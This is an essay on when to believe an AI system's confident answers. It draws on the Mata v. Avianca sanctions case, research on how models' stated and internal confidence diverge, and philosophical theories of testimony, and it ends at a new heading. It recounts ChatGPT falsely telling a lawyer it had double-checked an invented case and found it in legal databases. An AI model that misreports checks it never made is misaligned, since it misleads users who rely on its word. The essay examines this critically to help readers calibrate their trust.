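# When to trust an AI system's confident assertions

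## What it means to take an AI system's word

AI systems such as ChatGPT answer almost any question in fluent, confident prose, and people often treat that confidence as a reason to believe the answer. Whether it is a good reason depends on how often the system is right and whether it sounds more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Readers can't tell either of these from the answer alone. The best-known early case of someone trusting a chatbot and getting into trouble for it is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York lawsuit.

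### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes how Schwartz looked for them. He had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT and assumed it was a "super search engine". He first told it to argue the point, and it returned general statements without case law. He then asked for cases, for specific holdings and for more cases, and the chatbot produced them.

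Six of the decisions cited in the brief of 1 March did not exist. They looked real at a glance because they had case captions, docket numbers and the names of real judges, but the text was incoherent. In *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a wrongful death claim turned without explanation into a complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Avianca's lawyers reported within two weeks that they could not find most of the cited cases. When the court ordered copies in April, Schwartz supplied excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

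Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that it was. Hackaday's *ChatGPT v the Legal System* (2023) reproduces the rest of the exchange. When Schwartz asked for a source, the chatbot apologised for the confusion and wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found the case, and that it was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It added that the other cases were real too. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His first affidavit suggested that he had done so before one of the filings, but a later declaration put it in May, after the judge had threatened sanctions and when Schwartz already suspected the answer was false. Castel counted the conflict as evidence of bad faith.

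ChatGPT had not double-checked anything and had no way to consult the databases it named. The software developer Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, explained the reply as the most likely continuation of the conversation, because people who are asked "are you sure?" commonly write back that they have checked. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on Schwartz, the colleague who had signed the brief, and their firm. He faulted the lawyers for filing the cases without verifying them and then standing by them after clear warnings. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool.

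Many later chatbots can search the web, but such filings have continued. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark suit, *Flycatcher v. Affable*, in which a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist, and in February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client.

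### Testimony, deference and reliability

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that developers train on large collections of text to predict which word is likely to come next. The model writes sentences and whole pages by repeating this prediction. Developers then use human feedback to adjust the quality and tone of the output. When a model presents a false statement as fact, as happened with *Varghese*, researchers call it a hallucination.

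Philosophers call a statement testimony when the speaker offers it as true and the hearer believes it on that basis. They disagree about whether a chatbot can give testimony. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that a chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense and so cannot be sincere. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) adds that no speaker takes responsibility for a chatbot's words. The person reading the answer is in much the same position whether or not it counts as testimony. Magnus compares this to reading a stranger's claim online and ending up believing it or not. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) applies the theory of testimony to AI output without attributing beliefs to the model, on the similar ground that users may treat fluent assertions as testimony.

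Deferring to a source means believing an answer because the source gave it, without judging the reasons for it. Patients defer to doctors. Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who signed the brief in *Mata*, deferred to Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and read none of the cases it cited. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code and sees it work is not deferring to the chatbot, at least about whether the code runs.

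A source's reliability on a given kind of question is the share of its answers that are true. Magnus doubts that one percentage could describe a chatbot's reliability, since the rate varies with the model, the topic and the wording of the prompt, and developers keep changing the system. That is a good objection to a single figure for "ChatGPT". It is a weaker objection to a figure for how often one version cites federal appeals decisions correctly, although even that figure goes out of date when the developer changes the model.

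Verifying an AI system's reliability means checking a sample of its answers against an independent source. Schwartz had the beginnings of such a sample, because he had found two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase but could not find *Varghese*. One miss among three citations was a strong warning. Asking ChatGPT about *Varghese* added nothing to the sample, because the reply came from the source whose reliability was in doubt.

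A user can err by accepting wrong AI advice, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting correct advice, which is called underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) both define these errors by outcome, so even a sensible policy will produce some. Suppose a system gets 95 of 100 answers right. A user who accepts them all overrelies five times. A user who rejects ten at random avoids, on average, half an error but rejects nine and a half correct answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also requires users to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference, and it treats accepting everything an accurate system says as mere compliance. Compliance may still be the best policy for someone who cannot tell which answers are correct.

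### Three things called confidence

"Confidence" can mean an assured tone, a stated probability or the probabilities inside the model. People who write about AI easily switch between these meanings, but the three can indicate different levels of certainty about the same answer.

An AI system's tone comes from its wording, which may be a flat assertion or a hedge such as "I am not very sure". To compare hedges, researchers have to convert them into numbers, such as 0.3 for that phrase. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such wording may reflect the model's learned communication style more than its knowledge.

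A stated probability is a number the model writes on request. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a prompt that asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct. Tone and stated probability make up expressed confidence, which is the only sign of the model's confidence that most users see.

A model's internal probabilities are those it assigns, at each step, to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Kim and Kang score an answer by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so that long answers are not penalised for their length. For example, an answer with two tokens of probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. The score measures how likely the model is to generate that wording, adjusted for length, and this can differ from the chance that the answer is true.

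Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated and internal confidence in 30 openly available models. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, the average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was higher, at 0.48, for averages over whole tasks and models, but someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer needs the relation to hold for individual questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that small models answered 16 to 29% of questions correctly on a hard test with ten options per question, while their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their internal probabilities. These models are far weaker than the leading commercial systems, so the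 gaps may differ in size for those systems.

A model's internal confidence score depends on the text that comes before the answer, so it would be a mistake to treat that score as the model's true confidence and the stated number as a distortion of it. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. The average internal score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence also reflects more than the internal score. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traced it to activity inside the network just after the answer, and that activity accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence over and above what the token probabilities could explain. The internal score and the stated number therefore each need to be tested separately against the truth.

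### The argument

The case against believing an AI system because it sounds sure has four premises:

1. Deferring to an answer is reasonable to the degree that such answers, from that source, are likely to be true.
2. Expressed confidence is evidence that an answer is true only if confidence and truth go together in that source.
3. Whether they go together in a given AI system is something people have to find out.
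4. Someone who defers to a confident answer without finding out treats an untested sign as a tested one.

Taking an AI system's word because it sounds confident is risky unless someone has established how reliable the system is on that kind of question.

The opening premise bases deference only on how likely a source is to be right, however it arrives at its answers. Some philosophers of testimony would disagree, holding that a hearer may believe a speaker by default, without evidence of a good record. Magnus calls a chatbot's output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for truth, and concludes that a chatbot could never be an authority. Even if he is right about the lack of concern, a system that answered 99 of 100 questions of some kind correctly would be worth believing on questions of that kind. Magnus accepts this for simpler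 machines, and believes a retailer's website when it lists a product as out of stock.

Two imaginary assistants, each right 80 times in 100, illustrate the claim about confidence and truth. The first sounds certain every time, so a user can't use its certainty to tell right answers from wrong ones and has only the 80% record to go on. The second sounds certain 60 times and is right in 57 of those, then hedges 40 times and is right in 23. Its confident answers are 95% accurate and its hedged ones just under 58%, so its confidence is useful evidence. A user cannot tell from a single confident answer which assistant wrote it. The user needs either a good overall record or evidence that the system is more often right when it sounds confident.

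Users need not check for themselves whether a system is reliable. A hospital can rely on a clinical trial of an imaging system, provided that its own patients and scans resemble those in the trial. A further assurance from the system cannot replace such a check, as Schwartz's exchange with ChatGPT illustrates. Magnus thinks that consulting the same chatbot several times is little better than consulting it once. That may be too strong, since Kim and Kang cite earlier work in which agreement among repeated answers was a better guide to correctness than stated confidence. But the researchers still had to check the answers against the truth to learn this.

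### Why it is a shortcut

Believing a confident answer takes no time, and if the system is good, the answer is usually right. But errors are hard to notice, because a wrong answer feels like a success until someone checks it. Take someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a week, of which it gets 19 right, and who checks one answer a week at random. The chatbot misleads this person about once a week, but the checks catch an error only about once in 20 weeks.

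The other side caught the fake citations in *Mata* because it had a motive to look up every citation and the databases to do so. Few AI answers get that kind of scrutiny. Magnus expects people to consult chatbots mostly when they want a quick answer and don't intend to look further, and *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did worse.

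None of this implies that AI systems are generally unreliable. Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, some 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and had passed 2,000 by October 2026 (Ott, *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work*, 2026). The growth is alarming for courts, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has counted the filings in which lawyers used AI and the citations were sound. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, points out that some medical imaging systems detect disease more accurately than doctors, and warns that irrational scepticism leads people to reject the better judgment. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of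 quiz teams with AI partners, found that teams passed up correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and dropped a right answer for a wrong AI one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

The argument also doesn't require anyone to check every answer. Courts do require this of lawyers. The judge in *Flycatcher* held that counsel would have broken the rules merely by submitting cases he had not read, no matter how he had found them. But that is a professional duty that protects the client and the opponent. In general, checking a well-chosen sample of answers can justify believing many unchecked ones of the same kind, and when the stakes are low, checking may be more trouble than being wrong.

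## Whether a source must earn trust before it is believed

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs evidence that a speaker is reliable before believing what the speaker says. The dispute matters for AI because people often believe strangers without checking whether they are reliable, and a user might claim the same right to believe a chatbot.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares two people who tell you that your team won last night. One is a friend whom you know to be a reliable sports reporter, and you are clearly justified in believing her. The other is a stranger whom you have no reason to doubt, but also no reason to think reliable. Reductionists hold that you need evidence of the stranger's reliability to be justified in believing the news. Non-reductionists hold that you may believe the stranger unless you have a reason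 not to.

### Reductionism

Reductionists treat learning from testimony as a combination of perception, memory and inference. A hearer perceives that someone has made a statement, remembers how often such statements have turned out true, and infers that this one probably is. On this view a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if two conditions hold:

- The hearer has positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and these reasons do not themselves ultimately rest on testimony.
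- The hearer has no undefeated defeater, meaning no unanswered reason to think the testimony false or unlikely to be true.

Some hold that a source must earn trust before it is believed, a view philosophers usually trace to David Hume. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) quotes Hume's explanation that we believe witnesses because of the "usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses".

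Global reductionists require evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that hardly anyone could collect it. A hearer may have to rely on Bill to check what Alice said, and on Carly to check Bill, so the checking either becomes circular or never ends. No one has time to confirm a fair sample of history, medicine and biology in person, either. Elizabeth Fricker added that testimony is too varied to be judged as a whole, since the same friends may be reliable about their own taste in music but unreliable about politics.

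Fricker defends local reductionism, which requires the hearer to have evidence that the speaker is reliable on this subject and occasion. As DuVall explains Fricker's view, a speaker is trustworthy if she is sincere (she believes what she asserts) and competent (if she sincerely asserted the claim, it would be true). The hearer judges both by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker made the claim. A friend who reports seeing flying saucers may be joking, deluded or right, and the hearer should believe her only if the best explanation of her report is that she is sincere and competent.

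Young children are a problem for both kinds of reductionist. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to check a parent's record, yet surely learns things from what the parent says. Local reductionists also have trouble with a traveller who arrives in a new country and asks a passer-by for directions to a hotel. The traveller seems justified in believing the answer while knowing almost nothing about the speaker.

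Tim Kenyon replies that the traveller can draw on the context. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly observes that a hearer quickly recognises whether the speaker is a local, and that people who give directions mostly aim to inform and have little motive to deceive. This is a good reply for directions, but it would not help a traveller who asked the same passer-by whether the hotel was about to go bankrupt. Believing that answer looks much less justified.

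Some psychologists have found that people are poor at noticing when testimony is false, though other researchers dispute the evidence. If the finding is right, and if reductionism requires hearers to vet each speaker well, then people have far fewer justified beliefs than they suppose.

### Non-reductionism

Non-reductionists hold that a hearer needs no positive reasons to believe a speaker. The hearer is presumptively justified in believing the speaker unless they have an undefeated defeater, meaning a reason for doubt that has not itself been answered. On this view, a traveller may believe a passer-by, and a child may believe a parent, without evidence that either is reliable.

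Defenders of the view offer different grounds for this right. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that God or nature had given people matching dispositions to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend towards the truth, so a person may accept such a message unless there are stronger reasons against it. Christopher Insole, whose argument DuVall sets out, reasons by elimination that people must have a right to believe without confirmation, because they plainly gain knowledge from testimony but generally cannot confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy.

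Critics say that a default right to believe sources permits gullibility. Fricker's example is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In Jennifer Lackey's example, you see aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and appears to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no defeater in either case, meaning no particular reason to doubt the source, but believing the blog or the notebook would be irrational.

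A non-reductionist can answer the blogger case by saying that most readers know blogs contain a lot of nonsense, and that this knowledge is a defeater. The notebook is harder to explain this way because the reader knows nothing about the aliens, who may write fiction or use familiar words in unfamiliar senses. If the non-reductionist says that this ignorance is also a defeater, then only positive information about the aliens could remove it, which is what reductionists already require.

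Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson respond to the charge of gullibility by adding the condition that hearers must also watch for defeaters. This rules out someone who would believe a speaker no matter how oddly the speaker behaved. It helps less with the reader of the notebook, who could be alert and still not know what an unreliable alien's writing looks like.

### Hybrid views

Fricker has also proposed a compromise by age, on which adults need positive reasons and children in the developmental phase do not. Lackey's compromise, which she calls dualism, divides the work between speaker and hearer. DuVall lists her six conditions for knowing something from a speaker's testimony:

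1. The hearer believes the claim because of the content of the testimony.
2. The testimony is reliable or otherwise conducive to truth.
3. The hearer is a reliable or properly functioning recipient of testimony.
4. The environment is suitable for receiving reliable testimony.
5. The hearer has no undefeated defeaters.
6. The hearer has appropriate positive reasons for accepting the testimony.

The positive reasons can be much weaker than a reductionist would want. They only need to make it not irrational to believe the speaker, because the speaker's actual reliability provides the rest of the justification. The traveller's sense of the situation may be enough, and Lackey hopes that a child can meet such a low standard. Someone who reads the aliens' notebook has no such reasons and so doesn't meet it.

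The condition about the environment excludes beliefs that are true only by luck. In Lackey's example, Marvin asks Alfred what city they are in, and Alfred honestly and correctly answers Smithville. Everyone else in Smithville would have lied. Lackey denies that Marvin knows where he is, because he could so easily have asked someone else.

Because of the second and fourth conditions, a hearer can reason without error and still fail to gain knowledge. This makes Lackey's view hard to apply as advice, since nobody can follow "believe sources that are reliable" without some way of telling which ones are. But the view captures a point that matters to AI users, which is that believing a false answer in good faith doesn't make it true.

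### Whether AI output is testimony

All these theories are about testimony, and it is not obvious that a chatbot gives any. This matters most to non-reductionists, because their presumptive right to believe covers only testimony, not the readings of instruments such as thermometers. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, quote Goldberg's view that reliance on a thermometer is only as good as the user's own grounds for it, such as its observed record or reasons for trusting its maker. Reductionists require such grounds for believing speakers too. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that current language models cannot make assertions, but notes that this leaves open the dispute over reductionism, which is about the hearer's justification.

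Philosophers who deny that machines can give testimony usually argue that a machine has no intention to inform anyone, that nobody can judge it as a rational and responsible agent, or that people can rely on it but not trust it, because it can disappoint them but not betray them. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) collects these three arguments.

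Lackey restricts testimony to persons, but two of her cases make that restriction harder to defend. Stella, a creationist teacher, has read in textbooks that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe it, but she teaches it, and her pupils seem to learn it from her. Bertha has brain damage that makes her misperceive animals and lie about what she has seen, in patterns that cancel out. When she sees a deer, she takes it for a horse and then, meaning to lie, says she saw a deer. Her statements are reliable even though her beliefs are not, and Lackey concludes that the reliability of the statements is what matters.

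A language model might be like Bertha in producing reliable statements without reliable beliefs behind them. Her case shows that a hearer can learn from statements that are true for an odd reason, provided they are regularly true. It does not show that a speaker could do without beliefs and intentions altogether, because Bertha has both, even if they are the wrong ones.

In *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, Wheeler (2020) argues that at least some robots can testify. According to Freiman and Miller, he reasons that if a speaker need not believe what she says, an instrument's lack of belief should not disqualify it. On their account, he does require a testifier to be able to deceive or withhold information, since otherwise others could rely on it but not trust it. Freiman and Miller think this requirement is too strict, because it would mean that an airport announcement is testimony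 when an employee makes it but not when a computer plays the same words over the same loudspeaker.

"Quasi-testimony" is a proposed term for a machine's linguistic output that meets two conditions. The machine's makers must have designed it to produce the output in a way that strikes people as sufficiently like testimony, and the output must conform to an epistemic norm like the one that would govern human testimony in that context. An automated gate announcement qualifies, but a heart monitor's graph does not, because it is not language. Chatbots easily meet the first condition, since they resemble human speakers far more closely than loudspeakers do. It is doubtful whether they meet the second. A traveller knows that a gate announcement is supposed to state the correct gate, but the same chatbot writes fiction, advertising copy and legal citations in equally fluent prose.

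Freiman and Miller also listed four differences between human and machine assertion. Machines were not playful, they kept to scripts and set contexts, they made different kinds of error, and they lacked moral worth. Chatbots have since made the claims about playfulness and scripts outdated, and Freiman and Miller had said such a change would require them to rethink the notion. The point about errors still holds. Their example is a driver whose credit card was charged $81 billion for a tank of petrol, a mistake no human cashier would make.

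Others would treat AI as an instrument. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, describes Ernest Sosa's account of when a belief based on an instrument is justified. The instrument must be reliable, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as its past results or the word of others. Iizuka adds that people interpret instruments and do not simply believe them. Someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 usually concludes only that it is about 1:55, and a user can read a chatbot's answer with the same caution. This works for a date or quantity that is slightly off. It would not have helped Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, because *Varghese* was an invented case, not a real one with some details wrong.

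#### Standing behind one's words

Some writers think AI output lacks the responsibility that a person takes for an assertion. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that asserting something requires being answerable for it, so a machine's output can justify belief only where people accept responsibility for it. *Testimony Without a Testifier*, a post on a personal blog, gives the example of an expert who diagnoses a bug in your software and stakes something on the diagnosis. If the diagnosis misleads you, something has gone wrong beyond the inaccuracy.

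This resembles the assurance view in philosophy, on which a speaker's guarantee to the hearer is part of what justifies the hearer's belief. Lackey objects with a case of eavesdropping. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Your friend guaranteed this only to you, but if you and Evelyn are equally good judges and know the same things about your friend, your belief seems no better supported than hers. The guarantee by itself doesn't make the shop more likely to be open. It may still matter indirectly, because people who have to answer for their mistakes have a motive to avoid them.

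Freiman and Miller offer a counterexample to the demand that a source take responsibility for what it says. A constable on patrol wonders how his wife Betty is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman hanging out laundry, who shouts to Betty's neighbour, who shouts to Betty, and the answer "she's fine" returns by the same route. The messengers vouch only for having passed the message on, but the answer comes from Betty, who knows how she is. When a chatbot invents a court case, the claim does not come from anyone who knows the facts.

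In the widely discussed online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025) argues that people who assert something in public stake some reputation on it, which lets others track how reliable they are on different subjects. Readers can also ask them follow-up questions, cross-examine them and trace a claim to whoever first made it. In TsviBT's view, text from a language model has no mind behind it that is accountable in these ways, so people should not publish it as though someone had written it.

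Several readers objected that models do some of the things the essay says they can't, such as running code, correcting their own work and looking up new information. TsviBT replied that models lack the deeper processes that produce new concepts. Another reader pointed out that the ban on passing off generated text doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds, since much the same would apply to hiring a ghostwriter. The most useful reply for someone deciding what to believe compares two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture, and the other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model wrote both, the number would be just as valuable, because anyone can easily check it, but the accounts would be worthless.

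Most questions people ask chatbots fall between those that need a witness and those whose answers the reader can confirm at a glance. An answer about a drug's side effects reports facts that others have recorded, so it doesn't need a witness, but the reader can't immediately confirm it. In such cases, how the answer was produced is evidence of whether it is true. A public track record can supply part of that evidence. Testers can compile one for a model as well as for a person, although the model has nothing to lose if its record is poor.

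Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that coining new terms for AI output helps to answer the practical questions. He suggests treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers when reasoning about them, while watching for where the comparison fails. That seems right for users. Freiman's term "AI-testimony" applies to any output that states a proposition, is produced without another human's direct involvement, and seems to the user like human speech, so a false answer can qualify.

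### What each theory requires of an AI answer

| View | What justifies belief in general | What a user needs in order to believe an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global reductionism | Evidence that testimony as a whole is reliable | Evidence that AI answers as a whole are reliable, which hides large differences between subjects |
| Local reductionism | Evidence that this speaker is reliable on this occasion and subject | Evidence that this system is reliable on this kind of question, resting in the end on more than testimony |
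| Non-reductionism | No undefeated defeaters | If AI output is testimony, no unanswered reason for doubt; if not, the same grounds as for an instrument |
| Fricker's hybrid view | Positive reasons for adults, and only an absence of defeaters for young children | The same as local reductionism for adults; no reason for doubt for young children, if AI output is testimony |
| Lackey's hybrid view | A reliable speaker, a suitable environment, no defeaters and some positive reasons | If the view extends to machines, a system that is in fact reliable in this setting, some reason to think so, and no defeaters |
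| Instrument view | An instrument that is in fact reliable, and a non-arbitrary assumption that it is | A reliable system, plus experience of good results or word from others that it gives them |
| Assurance view | The speaker's guarantee, at least in part | A person or organisation that stands behind the answer |

Most of these views call for some evidence about the system. AI users would find it hard to satisfy a strict reading of the reductionist rule that reasons for trusting testimony can't themselves rest on testimony. Someone who reads that a system answered 95% of tax questions correctly is relying on the testers' word, so they also need reasons to trust the testers that don't come from further testimony. Sosa's account makes it easier to justify accepting the testers' word. The argument that an AI system's reliability must be established doesn't depend on the strict reading, because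 it allows a user to rely on someone else's check.

DuVall applies Fricker's reductionism, Insole's non-reductionism and Lackey's dualism to language models and concludes that the models do not qualify as ordinary testifiers under any of the three. He says that on Fricker's account, users cannot assess a model's sincerity because it has no body language or motives to weigh. But he also argues that a model can be a credible expert, meeting up to eight of eleven criteria, one of which is its track record. A record of true answers on a subject is the kind of positive reason that local reductionists accept. DuVall notices the tension between his two conclusions, and the one about experts seems sounder.

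Under Lackey's dualism, he objects that models are an unsuitable environment, like Smithville, because studies have found them unreliable on a wide range of topics. The studies he cites date from 2023 to 2025, so they tested older models than those now in use. The objection also depends on how broadly the environment is defined. If a system is right about nearly every unit conversion and wrong about many court cases, a user who asks it to convert miles to kilometres is not in an environment like Smithville.

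### Extending default trust to machines

Non-reductionism, the view that a hearer may believe a speaker without first having evidence of the speaker's reliability, offers the best case for believing a chatbot in the same way. If a traveller may believe a passer-by's directions on this basis, requiring a chatbot to prove reliable first looks like prejudice, particularly when it has more information about geography. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people who already rely on AI output in their reasoning and decisions have granted it standing, and should evaluate it by the procedures they apply to testimony generally.

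However, the same procedure can lead to different levels of trust. The same paper notes that people routinely adjust their trust in AI according to the subject, the difficulty of the task and the system's record. They do this with human speakers too. The traveller who believes a passer-by about the hotel would want more evidence before accepting the same person's advice on chest pains. If context supports belief in ordinary strangers, as Kenyon argues, then the traveller has some evidence for trusting the passer-by, and the user needs to ask how far the context of a chatbot's answer supports believing it.

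Insole's argument by elimination also loses its force when applied to chatbots. It starts from the fact that people gain knowledge from one another and could not have checked most of it. Without human testimony, a person would know almost no history, science or geography. But someone who suspends judgement about a chatbot's unsupported answers can still turn to libraries, colleagues and search engines, and can often check the answers.

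#### Reid's ground for the default

Reid's explanation relied on three dispositions that people share. In a conversation with a chatbot, only the user's inclination to believe what they read clearly remains.

A language model has at best an indirect counterpart to the human disposition to tell the truth. People trying to state facts wrote much of its training text. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* argues that a model inherits the products of human testimony but not the standing of a person who testifies. The text's history supports the model's claims only if training preserves the corrections that tied the original statements to the facts. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of sources, the origin of claims or exact wording. The fake decisions in *Mata* fit that prediction well, since they had the form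 of judicial opinions but no real cases behind them.

The same example weakens any appeal to Burge. Intelligible text may be good evidence of a rational author when only rational authors can produce it, but a system that has learned to continue text can produce it even if nothing rational has checked the content.

A defender of default trust could reply that Reid required only that people be disposed to tell the truth, not that hearers verify this. By analogy, if developers have trained a system to be truthful, its users may believe it without knowing how the training went. This may be correct for a well-trained system. But it entitles only users of truthful systems to believe what they are told, and users can't tell from an answer whether the system is truthful. Developers can also change a model's behaviour with an update, whereas human dispositions are fairly stable.

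Reid's remaining disposition, the sense of when not to trust a speaker, may matter more than either of the others. Iizuka reports that Adam Carter defended non-reductionism about ChatGPT in a 2023 talk on the ground that users can filter its output. Iizuka shows how powerful a filter could be. Let *a* be the chance that the system's answer is true and *b* the chance that the user judges it correctly, believing it if true and ignoring it if false. The chance that a believed answer is true is then

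*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

A discerning user can get reliable information from a mediocre source. If a system is right 60% of the time, and the user judges both its true and its false assertions correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the assertions the user accepts will be true (0.54 / 0.58).

The calculation assumes that the user is as good at rejecting falsehoods as at accepting truths. If the user accepts 90% of true answers but also 60% of false ones, because the false ones read just as well, the chance that a believed answer is true falls to 0.54 / 0.78, or about 69%, which is not much better than believing everything. Iizuka himself doubts that human filters suit AI. He writes that nobody knows whether AI systems give off signs of falsehood as people do, and that users who unconsciously treat a program as a person may apply the wrong filter. How well people filter AI answers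 should be tested by experiment, and a user who relies on the filter needs some evidence that it works.

#### Hallucination as a defeater

Most users have heard that language models sometimes make things up. DuVall suggests that users have a defeater (a reason not to believe the model) even before they consider the error rate, because they may not want to trust a process that chooses words by probability. This goes too far, because an unfamiliar process discredits a source only if it makes the source's statements less likely to be true. People rightly believe thermometers, even though mercury expanding in a tube is nothing like human judgement.

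The fact that models hallucinate is a better candidate for a defeater, but it is not enough on its own. People also lie, misremember and repeat rumours, and Freiman and Miller even deny that human testimony is generally reliable. If occasional errors were enough to defeat belief in anything a source said, nobody could learn from what other people say. A defeater has to indicate that a statement is false or unlikely to be true, and knowing that a system errs in 2% of its answers on a subject does not indicate either.

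Users usually know that an AI system's accuracy varies a great deal between kinds of question, but they often don't know which kind they have asked. That uncertainty is more troubling than a low error rate would be. Users also have a better idea of where people make mistakes than of where AI systems hallucinate. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time on well-documented questions and 40% of the time on obscure ones, and the user can't tell which kind this is. If the user treats the two as equally likely, the answer has a 69% chance of being true. That is enough for a guess, but not enough to simply believe the answer. The user needs evidence of how accurate the system is on questions of this kind, or an independent check of the answer.

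A non-reductionist who knows how much AI accuracy varies needs much the same evidence as a local reductionist. The two still disagree about users who have never heard of hallucination. On the simplest form of non-reductionism, these users may believe a chatbot until they learn about hallucination, provided that its answers count as testimony. Ignorance of a source's faults would then put a believer in a better position, which is odd. Lackey avoids this result by holding that an unreliable source cannot give a hearer knowledge, even if the hearer has not discovered that it is unreliable.

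## Why a confident manner is a weaker sign in an AI than in a person

People often judge a claim by how sure the speaker sounds. This is reasonable because people tend to sound surer when they know more, and someone who is confident and wrong loses credibility once others find out. Much of this justification is missing or weaker for an AI system.

### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, illustrate it with two friends choosing between two restaurants. Ava and Ben would rather eat together than apart. Ava has heard from her sister that one restaurant is much better, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably state her preference more firmly, so Ben does well to go along with her even if she never mentions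 her sister.

Judging what people know by how confident they sound works only if they express confidence in proportion to their knowledge and want the same outcome as the listener. A used-car dealer who is sure that a car will last five more years may know more about it than the customer. But the dealer wants a sale, so the customer has little reason to trust that confidence.

Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic on 56 students working in pairs. Both partners saw the same nine photographs of suspects, but one had a good computer-made likeness of the culprit and the other had a likeness that resembled nobody in particular. They could talk but could not see each other's likeness. They earned 40p each if both picked the culprit, 20p each if they agreed on an innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed. The partner with the good likeness was more confident and prevailed on 61% of trials,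 against 32% for the other partner. In an easier task, comparing the sizes of shapes, the figures were 86% and 8%. Some of this persuasion may have come from the partners' descriptions of what they saw and not from their confidence. A third experiment found similar effects when partners typed messages instead of meeting face to face, so people can pick up on confidence without hearing a voice or seeing a face.

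In these experiments, the more confident partner usually knew more. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested advisers whose greater confidence did not reflect greater knowledge. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, but both predicted the same number of stocks correctly, according to a Wake Forest University (2001) press release. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought each adviser had made.

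Not everyone takes greater confidence as a sign of greater expertise. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation allows a lot of certainty.

Human confidence can also be very good evidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that an eyewitness's first identification of a suspect is surprisingly accurate when made with high confidence and prone to error when made with low confidence. Their conclusion covers only first identifications made under proper testing conditions, so the value of a witness's confidence depends on how the police conducted the test.

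### What confident speakers risk

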